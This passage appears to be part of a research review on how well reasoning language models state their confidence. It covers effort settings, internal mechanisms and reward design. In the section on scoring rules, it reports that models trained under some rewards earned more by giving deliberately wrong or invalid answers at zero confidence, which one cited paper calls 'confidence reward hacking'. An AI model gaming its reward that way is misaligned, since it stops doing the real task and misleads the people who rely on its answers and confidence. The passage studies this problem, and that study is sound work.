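Mei and colleagues varied the amount of thinking in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran o3-mini at its low, medium and high effort settings, estimated how many thinking tokens each setting used, and gave Claude matching budgets. The other two models in their study didn't offer enough control over thinking to be included.

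Averaged over the two models and all the datasets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The abstract mentions only that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, which is true of only some results. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points between low and high effort and ECE fell by 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

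In an overconfident model, ECE is roughly mean confidence minus accuracy, and all three results fit this relationship. On GPQA, more effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5, which implies that mean confidence also rose, but only by about five points. On SimpleQA, where thinking can do little to help with facts the model never stored, confidence rose more than accuracy.

At higher effort, the models also gave more answers a confidence between 90% and 95%, and a smaller share of those answers were right. They failed to give a usable answer more often too, particularly on GPQA. If those failures were mostly on hard questions, the measured gain in accuracy on GPQA is slightly too large.

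### Confidence in answers that stay wrong

Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. On these questions, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. They suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought.

Every answer in this group is wrong, so accuracy is zero at every confidence level and ECE equals the mean stated confidence. The result therefore means that o3-mini became about seven points more confident in answers that stayed wrong. This isn't evidence of worse calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model can show the same pattern.

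Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort, states 50% confidence on each and gets 50 right. At high effort, it states 80% on each and gets 80 right, including the original 50. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases. But on the 20 questions it got wrong both times, its confidence rose from 50% to 80%, so the ECE on those questions rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Any model whose stated confidence rises with its accuracy will become more confident in some of its remaining mistakes unless it can identify them.

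For a user, it matters whether confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. If o3-mini's confidence rose by ten points on its right answers, compared with the seven-point rise on its wrong ones, its stated confidence would probably separate right answers from wrong ones better than before. Mei and colleagues don't report this comparison or AUROC.

### Predicting how sure climate experts are

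The experiment by Lacombe and colleagues did not measure whether too much thinking damages calibration, although their paper is often cited for that claim and its title states it.

The researchers took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many of their findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to predict them. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 of these statements with thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens.

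With no thinking, the model predicted 41.7% of the labels correctly. Thinking budgets of 64 to 192 tokens raised accuracy to as much as 45.0%, a budget of 768 tokens lowered it to about 35.7%, and the largest budget returned it to 41.7%. With 300 statements, the margin of error on each figure is more than five points either way, so the early gain could be due to chance. On a second test, predicting how firmly cancer researchers classify substances as carcinogenic, accuracy was 66.9% without thinking and 62.2% with the largest budget.

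The paper measures "overconfidence" as the difference between the average label the model predicted and the average label the experts chose. On the climate statements, this difference rose from 6% to 21.3% as the budget grew from zero to 384 tokens, so the model increasingly overestimated how sure the scientists were. The difference doesn't measure how sure the model was of its own predictions, which the researchers never asked about. A model could predict "very high" for every statement, give each prediction a 25% chance of being right, and be perfectly calibrated if a quarter of the labels were "very high".

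The study still suggests that more thinking can make a model worse at judgements that depend on knowing the evidence, but it shouldn't count as evidence about stated confidence.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Yoon and colleagues added thinking more directly, by appending the word "Wait" when a model reached the end of its trace, letting it continue, and repeating this for several rounds. The Brier score on NonambigQA didn't reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity. Another possibility is that a model pushed past its natural stopping point has already covered the alternatives it can generate and mostly repeats itself.

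Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, give the most explicit theory that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but their paper is also the weakest. They asked a Llama chat model 47 trick questions, using prompts that called for more and more reasoning. Their theory predicts that ECE falls and then rises as reasoning increases, but ECE was lowest, at 0.015, with the most reasoning. That figure can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the overconfidence gap on the same answers, which they report as 0.245.

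### Some thinking or more thinking

The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because they compare different things. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared a full thinking trace with a short one or none. Mei and colleagues compared a large amount of thinking with a smaller amount, and their models did some thinking in every case.

Stated confidence may even move in opposite directions in the two comparisons. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's estimated mean confidence was 82% with no trace and 69% with a complete one, whereas more effort raised confidence in Mei and colleagues' test. A plausible explanation is that a model with no trace states a high number by default, and that early thinking lowers the number by producing other possible answers. Once the model has settled on an answer, further thinking mostly consists of checks that support it, as at the end of the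 trace about Cleisthenes.

This explanation is a guess. The two results come from different models and different questions, and nobody has followed one model from no thinking to a very large budget while recording its confidence in right and wrong answers separately. The explanation also can't hold for every model, because EXAONE 4.0-32B became more confident on hard questions about Korean culture when Ko and colleagues switched on thinking.

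Thinking settings are only a rough guide to how much a model thinks. A budget is a limit, and a model may stop well short of it. Switching thinking off doesn't remove all of it either, as *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found with Qwen3-8B. The amount of thinking may therefore differ less between two settings than their names suggest.

### Effort settings in newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three effort levels on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer with a probability from 0 to 100. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, and was 0.121 at high effort. The small difference between standard and high is probably chance.

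The improvement from low to standard effort could come from more correct answers, more accurate confidence or both, because the Brier score reflects both. The mix of questions also matters. A quarter were calculations and a quarter were puzzles about physical objects, where thinking should help. Another quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest asked for things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A test with a larger share of calculations might show a larger benefit from effort.

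Refusals complicate the result slightly. OpenAI's models sometimes declined to reproduce a word from a book, often on copyright grounds. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which gives an average Brier score of 0.1875, so a change in the refusal rate between effort levels would change the overall score.

Reasoning effort made no clear difference in a test of numerical estimates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. For each statistic, the models gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ran at up to three effort levels, and two chat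 models served as controls.

The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. Averaged over the nine reasoning models, this rate didn't change significantly with effort. The ranges became wider relative to the estimates as effort increased, so more thinking didn't simply make the models more certain. This differs from what Mei and colleagues found, although a range around a number expresses confidence differently from a probability that an answer is right.

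The comparison with low effort is unreliable for some models. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions at low effort, because it used all 2,000 of its allowed tokens on thinking. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% at low effort but answered every question at high effort. The questions each model answered at low effort tended to be easier, which makes low effort look better than it was.

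As effort increased, GPT-5.2's accuracy improved mostly early on, as GPT-5's Brier score did. Its median error fell from 70.6% of the true value at low effort to 39.0% at medium, then only to 37.3% at high. But which model was used mattered more than the effort setting. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

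## What is the stated number a report of?

A stated confidence appears to report how likely an answer is to be right, but a model could arrive at that number in several ways. Researchers have proposed three accounts, which differ on whether to expect reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately than chat models.

On the stored-belief account, the model already has an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, and it reports that estimate as a number. A chat model could then state its confidence as accurately as a reasoning model without writing anything first. Long reasoning would help only if it improved the estimate.

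On the trace-summary account, the stated number summarises the possible answers and doubts the model has written out, rather than reporting an estimate it already had. A chat model that answers at once has nothing to summarise, so its number should be almost uninformative. A reasoning model's number should improve as its trace covers more possibilities, and another reader of the trace should arrive at a similar number.

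On the commitment account, the number expresses how committed the model is to its answer. So it should be a better predictor of whether the model later keeps the answer than of whether the answer is right. Reasoning models would not automatically state their confidence more accurately than chat models. Long reasoning would improve accuracy if it made a model more committed to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and reduce it if it made the model more committed to its answers whether or not they were right.

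### Forcing a model to reason for longer

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue for the trace-summary account. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 open-ended questions about facts and mathematics. To control how long the model reasoned, they cut the trace off at a set budget and added the word "Wait" if it tried to stop early. The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

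They compared this percentage with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of sampled answers with meaning *k*, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Podolak and Verma had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning, and took the most common answer as the model's answer. The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they all have different meanings. High entropy is a sign that the model is unsure.

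The table compares the methods. Tokens are the average number the model wrote per question, added up over all ten samples for semantic entropy.

| Questions | Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | stated confidence, short reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Maths | stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
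| Maths | stated confidence, short reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Maths | semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |
| All | stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | stated confidence, short reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning brought stated confidence close to semantic entropy, although accuracy hardly changed. On maths questions, this took about 3,500 tokens. With up to 500 tokens, the AUROC for all questions rose to 0.80. Mean confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model was still very overconfident when wrong.

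Yoon and colleagues found no reliable benefit from adding "Wait", but they added it to traces the model had already finished. Most of the gain here came from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning, so the two results are consistent.

"Matching" semantic entropy means reaching a similar AUROC, but the two methods were applied to different answers. Semantic entropy was measured on quick answers, only 25% of which were right on maths, and stated confidence on answers the model had reasoned about.

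The model's output probabilities contained a good deal of information about which questions it would get wrong, even without written reasoning. Podolak and Verma sampled ten answers with no written reasoning, and the spread of those answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88. This is evidence against their conclusion that the model has no internal uncertainty information to draw on until it has written out its reasoning. Their experiment shows only that the model's stated confidence reflected little of the information in its output probabilities.

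*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this kind of problem a "readout failure". It reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage, even though their activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes each token) contain useful signals. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signal for being right and the signal for stated confidence point in unrelated directions.

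### Can another model get the same confidence from the trace?

Podolak and Verma also gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. It listed the candidate answers in each trace and then predicted which one R1-Distill-Qwen would choose. They used the entropy of that prediction as GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty.

With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence. The researchers take this to mean that the trace contains almost all of the confidence signal. But the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, even though they were about equally good at finding errors.

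The setup also made the reader's task easier. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to add both the correct answer and R1-Distill-Qwen's final answer to the list of candidates. When the final answer was correct, the two were the same, so correct answers would tend to produce shorter lists, which leave less room for uncertainty. R1-Distill-Qwen was also instructed to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so its traces contained remarks such as "I'm pretty confident". A reader could use those remarks without weighing the alternatives.

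Even perfect agreement between the doubts in the trace and the final number wouldn't rule out a stored belief, because an internal estimate could produce both. R1-Distill-Qwen stated higher confidence when Yoon and colleagues deleted the alternatives from its traces, which is better evidence that the text itself matters.

### Do traces cover the answers a model might give?

One version of the trace-summary account treats reasoning as a substitute for repeated sampling, in which the model goes through the answers it might have given and notes how much they vary. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. They told models to describe every answer they considered possible, then measured how well the description represented 50 answers sampled from the same model.

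Another model predicted a word hidden in a further sampled answer, once from the description and once from the 50 samples. The description's score is the difference between the two predictions, so lower is better.

On three sets of factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 108 (lower is better) when it reasoned and then described the possibilities. It scored 96 when it gave a single ordinary answer, with no reasoning and no mention of alternatives, and 91 when it summarised ten sampled answers. The order was the same for the three other reasoning models, although for two of them the reasoned description was only slightly worse than the ordinary answer.

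Part of the problem is that reasoning can bring up answers the model would hardly ever give. When the chat model Qwen2.5-72B was prompted to reason step by step, its description included several different answers on 36% of questions, even though its sampled answers to those questions all agreed.

A trace is therefore a poor guide to the other answers the model might give. It could still help in judging confidence, because an alternative that the model rarely gives may be the right one. In the same test of Qwen2.5-72B, descriptions written after step-by-step reasoning included the right answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for single answers.

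### An estimate formed with the answer

The most direct evidence for a stored belief comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). The experiments mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B as a chat model. The model was given a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked for its confidence without reasoning. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, which is hard to explain if a model without a reasoning trace has nothing to report.

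The researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when someone asks for it or earlier. They focused on the line break just after the answer. A model processes text in order, so its activations at that point can't reflect a request that comes later. When they altered those activations, the stated confidence changed.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's activations at the line break with those from another question. If the model had been confident about the original question and unsure about the other one, its stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Control swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't have this effect.

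They also blocked the model from looking back at parts of the text when it stated its confidence. Blocking the line break changed about 21% of responses, roughly twice as many as blocking the question and answer, which made no more difference than blocking an unimportant token. The model had apparently formed its estimate by the end of the answer and retrieved it later.

The answer's token probability accounts for only part of this estimate. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, so the model seems to compute this estimate only after writing the answer.

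Kumaran and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, Magistral Small. Its activations predicted its stated confidence increasingly well as the trace went on, and best at the trace's last token. Replacing the activations after the answer again changed the stated confidence, but disrupting them had no clear effect, perhaps because the same information was available throughout the trace. In this model, the internal estimate seems to build up during the written reasoning, which fits a combination of the stored-belief and trace-summary accounts. The result comes from one model on trivia questions, and a model doesn't necessarily use every signal that researchers can detect in its activations.

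### Confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran's later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tests the commitment account. Each model answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence on a ten-label scale. Later it was given the answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or abstain. It had not been told about this choice when it stated its confidence. Reasoning models were also given their earlier trace for both the confidence rating and the choice.

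For each model and question set, Kumaran calculated how well stated confidence predicted the choice and how well it predicted correctness:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The median gap was 0.13 for chat models (eight combinations of model and question set) and 0.16 for reasoning models (sixteen combinations). The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.83), but this doesn't show that the gaps are equal, because there were few combinations and the reasoning models also answered two harder question sets that the chat models didn't. The gap was positive in every reasoning-model combination except Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam.

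Qwen3-235B was tested with thinking on and off, which allows a closer comparison. With thinking off, it had to choose an option without any reasoning. The version of SimpleQA used here is multiple-choice.

| Question set | Thinking | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | off | 65% | 0.268 | 0.557 | 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | on | 81% | 0.139 | 0.535 | 0.155 |
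| MMLU-Pro | off | 43% | 0.311 | 0.645 | 0.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 87% | 0.052 | 0.692 | 0.183 |

Thinking lowered ECE on both sets, but accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. AUROC for correctness changed little. The gap grew on both sets, which would mean that thinking tied stated confidence more closely to the later choice than to the truth. But this is weak evidence, because the model abstained on only about 23 of the MMLU-Pro questions with thinking on.

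### Could an honest estimate produce the same gap?

The gap can be positive even if the stated number is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and states 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. It commits to every answer at 90% and abstains on every answer at 60%. Its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, so the gap is 0.30, which is larger than in most of the real models.

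Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it with a residual analysis. In chat models, the token probability of the chosen option predicts correctness better than stated confidence does, so it can stand in for the evidence that the answer is right. A regression then removes from stated confidence whatever the token probability can account for:

$$\text{stated confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{token probability} + \varepsilon$$

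The remainder, *ε*, is the residual. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would predict neither correctness nor the later choice. In the eight chat-model combinations, it predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). After the reverse calculation, the residual of token probability predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice (0.63).

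This shows that stated confidence and the later choice share a component that has little to do with correctness, but that component could be either readiness to commit or a mistaken belief. If a model wrongly thinks an answer is very likely to be right, the mistake will raise its stated confidence and also make it commit. The residual would then predict the choice but not correctness, as it does here. The argument rules out only errors that affect the stated number but not the later choice.

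The analysis is weaker still for reasoning models. By the end of a trace, the token probability of the chosen answer is often close to 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Kumaran therefore measured it shortly before the end of the trace on two of the question sets, but it was still usually above 99%. The measure was available for only seven of the sixteen combinations. In four of those, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did, so removing token probability from stated confidence still leaves plenty of information about correctness.

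For these models, Kumaran also controlled for whether each answer was right. Stated confidence kept a median of about 87% of its power to predict the choice to commit or abstain. But the honest model's stated confidence in the example above would keep all of its predictive power, because the model would still commit to right answers at 90% and abstain on right answers at 60%.

### Evidence from inside Gemma

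Kumaran also examined activations in Gemma 4 31B with thinking off. Just after the model answered, before it was offered the chance to abstain, its activations predicted whether it would abstain (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether its answer was correct (0.66). Before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about abstaining appeared after the model had answered.

The signal was also close to a yes-or-no decision. The activations formed two clusters along the direction that best predicted the choice. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the cases, and the model abstained 15.3% of the time. When Kumaran pushed the activations in a direction linked to low stated confidence but not to token probability, the model abstained more often.

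These results support the commitment account more directly than the gap does, because they link the internal confidence signal to the decision to abstain. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising than it looks, since a model's later choice depends on its own activations, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have learned. Gemma wasn't reasoning at length, so there is no comparable evidence from inside a reasoning model.

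### Combining the accounts

The evidence is strongest against the strict trace-summary account, which holds that a model has no internal estimate until it writes out its reasoning. Chat models can state somewhat informative confidence without writing a trace, and Gemma's stated confidence depends on activations that form as it finishes its answer. A weaker version, in which the trace supplies evidence for the internal estimate, fits the results from Magistral and from Yoon and colleagues' edited traces.

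The stored-belief and commitment accounts are harder to separate and may describe the same internal state. Kumaran doesn't deny that the number expresses confidence, and notes that a subjective estimate can do so even when it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. A plausible combination is that the model judges its answer as it finishes writing it, using evidence from the question and the trace, and that this judgement affects both the number it states and how readily it later commits to the answer.

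If so, reasoning models have better evidence for judging their confidence but don't necessarily report that judgement more faithfully. Their stated confidence should become more accurate when the trace contains evidence that an answer is wrong, and less accurate when the trace only adds arguments for the answer already chosen. This would explain why the benefit of reasoning varies so much between kinds of question.

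Researchers could help separate belief from readiness to commit by varying the consequences of a mistake. After a model finishes an answer but before it states its confidence, they could tell it that a wrong answer would be either harmless or very serious. The chance that the answer is right would be the same in both cases, so the stated confidence should fall with more serious consequences only if it reflects readiness to commit as well as, or instead of, belief. Running the test with thinking on and off would show whether long reasoning changes what the number reflects.

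## Does training on correct answers teach a model to state its confidence well?

Training on correct answers does not directly teach a model to state its confidence well. Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. In most controlled experiments, this training made stated confidence higher and less informative. Researchers have had much better results when they also rewarded accurate confidence.

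### Why the stated number doesn't affect the reward

In GRPO, a common form of this training, the model writes several responses to each problem. A program scores each response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

When training rewards only correct answers, a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 95% or 20% confidence. "I don't know" also gets 0, so guessing scores better on average than declining to answer. Mehul Damani, who studied this reward at MIT, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that it gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty".

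When a model states its confidence during training, the number is rewarded or penalized along with the rest of the response. But a number stated after the answer can't change whether the answer is right, so every possible number is rewarded and penalized in the same proportion. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that the effects on stated confidence cancel on average.

Training on correct answers can improve a model's stated confidence only indirectly. Rewarding right answers may lead a model to check its work and try alternatives, which could give it better evidence for how confident to be. But the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the stated confidence, so a model that learns to write more decisive solutions might also state higher confidence.

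Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding only correctness inevitably causes overconfidence, because a model can maximise the reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. But a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward, so their proof shows only that this overconfidence is possible. The proof also concerns the probability the model gives a response, not the confidence stated in it. In their more informative experiment, correctness-only training of Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to over 0.98. These figures are probably stated confidence, because the paper's token-based measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens and would be close to zero for a long solution.

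### Before and after correctness-only training

The table shows scores from three studies before and after training with a reward for correctness only. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Finlay and colleagues trained their two models on maths, as did Wang and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned at length.

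| Starting model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | six unfamiliar sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | six unfamiliar sets | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Finlay's 7B model | maths | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| Finlay's 7B model | GPQA | 35.7% → 38.6% | 0.419 → 0.609 | 0.584 → 0.503 |
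| Finlay's 30B model | maths | 75.1% → 83.3% | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.609 → 0.528 |
| Finlay's 30B model | GPQA | 54.0% → 59.9% | 0.248 → 0.400 | 0.626 → 0.503 |
| Qwen3-8B | eight maths sets | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Qwen3-8B | eight general sets | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in only two rows, and in both, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. If mean confidence is estimated as accuracy plus ECE, as before, it appears to have risen in every row. AUROC improved in one row, by 0.013.

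After training, Qwen2.5-7B stated close to 100% confidence on almost every question, but its output still contained information about which answers were wrong. On HotpotQA, the token probability of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. A second model, which Damani and colleagues trained to judge Qwen2.5-7B's responses, had an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of only 0.07.

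These results seem to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning improved calibration on reasoning tests. The amount of reasoning may explain some of the difference. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, too few to include many alternatives or failed checks. Zeng and colleagues' models had already learned to write long traces. Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC rose slightly on maths, also reasons at length. If correctness-only training improves stated confidence, it may do so only in models that write enough to reveal their mistakes.

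### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated number counts. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the new reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

With 100% confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. With 60% confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36.

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

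$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the second form. Its last term is zero when *c* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets its highest average reward, *p*², by stating its true chance of being right.

Suppose *p* is 0.6. Stating 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.35 for stating 50% and 0.20 for stating 100%. With the ordinary reward, all three earn an average of 0.6.

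The model still gets a higher average reward for answers that are more likely to be right, because *p*² rises with *p*. An answer with a 50% chance of being right can get at most 0.25 on average, and one that is certain to be wrong gets 0 when given with 0% confidence.

Training needs both parts of the reward. With the penalty alone, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the penalty, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

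Some other scoring rules have the same weakness even with a reward for correctness. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given at 60% confidence, scores about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0, so it is again the better choice. On a toy task of predicting which of five outcomes would come next, a model trained with this reward gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier penalty made real predictions and got 34.4% right. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't fall into this pattern and was only slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier penalty.

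*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this problem "confidence reward hacking" and reports that it can also occur on practical datasets. The paper finds that models tend to become overconfident or underconfident depending on which the reward favours. Small differences in how developers set the reward could therefore explain some of the differences between commercial models' stated confidence.

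### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, training one pair of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 maths problems. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the models often had to answer without enough information. Each cell gives the score with the correctness-only reward, then with the Brier penalty.

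| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Maths | three maths sets | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Maths | five unfamiliar sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

Accuracy differed by at most 2.3 points, too little to explain these gains. On a SimpleQA question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, both HotpotQA-trained models named the wrong person. The model trained on correctness alone stated 100% confidence. The other stated 25% and wrote that the name it had given was not well known in the field.

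The averages for unfamiliar questions hide large errors in both directions. On SimpleQA, the model trained with the penalty got 12% right and stated roughly 46% confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it got 91% right and stated roughly 61%. Its confidence rose by only about 15 points while its accuracy rose by 79, a strong version of the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues measured. The correctness-only model had a much lower ECE on CommonsenseQA (0.09 against 0.30), but only because it is always nearly certain and the questions were easy. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the model trained with the penalty.

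The prompts also differed. The model trained with the penalty wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, while the correctness-only model gave a number after the researchers added a sentence to the end of its response. This difference explains little of the gap in ECE. When the correctness-only model also wrote an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the penalty skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

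Rewarding a model for declining to answer was less effective. Damani and colleagues trained another model that earned half a point for saying "I don't know", and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. This reward teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but not to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% one.

Ma and colleagues argue that using one reward both to raise accuracy and to reduce overconfidence lowers accuracy, because the two goals conflict during training. They reward the reasoning and the confidence separately, and report 4.3% higher accuracy on maths than with Damani and colleagues' method. But in Wang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate on maths with the combined reward than with a reward for correctness alone (65.3% against 64.2%).

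### Habits that are hard to train away

A reward can only act on the numbers that a model actually states. Wang and colleagues found that this limits training when a model starts with a habit of stating a few high numbers. They derived how strongly the Brier penalty pushes a model towards a particular number *i*:

$$\text{push}_i = \pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

Here *π<sub>i</sub>* is how often the model states that number, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the average reward for stating it, and *ū* is the average reward over all the numbers it states. The first factor means that a rarely stated number gets only a small push, even if stating it would earn a high reward.

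Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other. The push towards stating 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues saw this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B with three different confidence rewards. ECE improved during training, but AUROC got worse, falling from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Across eight responses to the same question, the model gave, on average, at most about five different confidence values. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence differed by only 9.7 points.

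Both measures still improved on the eight maths tests. AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after it, and ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.145. The fall in AUROC during training may reflect which questions the researchers used. They dropped questions on which all eight responses were right or all were wrong, and right answers are easiest to tell from wrong ones on those questions.

Wang and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning to widen the range of confidence levels the model states. They sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced the confidence in each response with the average of two values: the share of the 50 that were right, and 1 if that response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, a right response would get 80% and a wrong one 30%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, and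 had it imitate the reasoning only in right responses.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. Fine-tuning alone made the model's confidence much too low on easy problems. On GSM8K, where the model got about 95% of answers right, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31 after fine-tuning, then returned to 0.03 after reinforcement learning.

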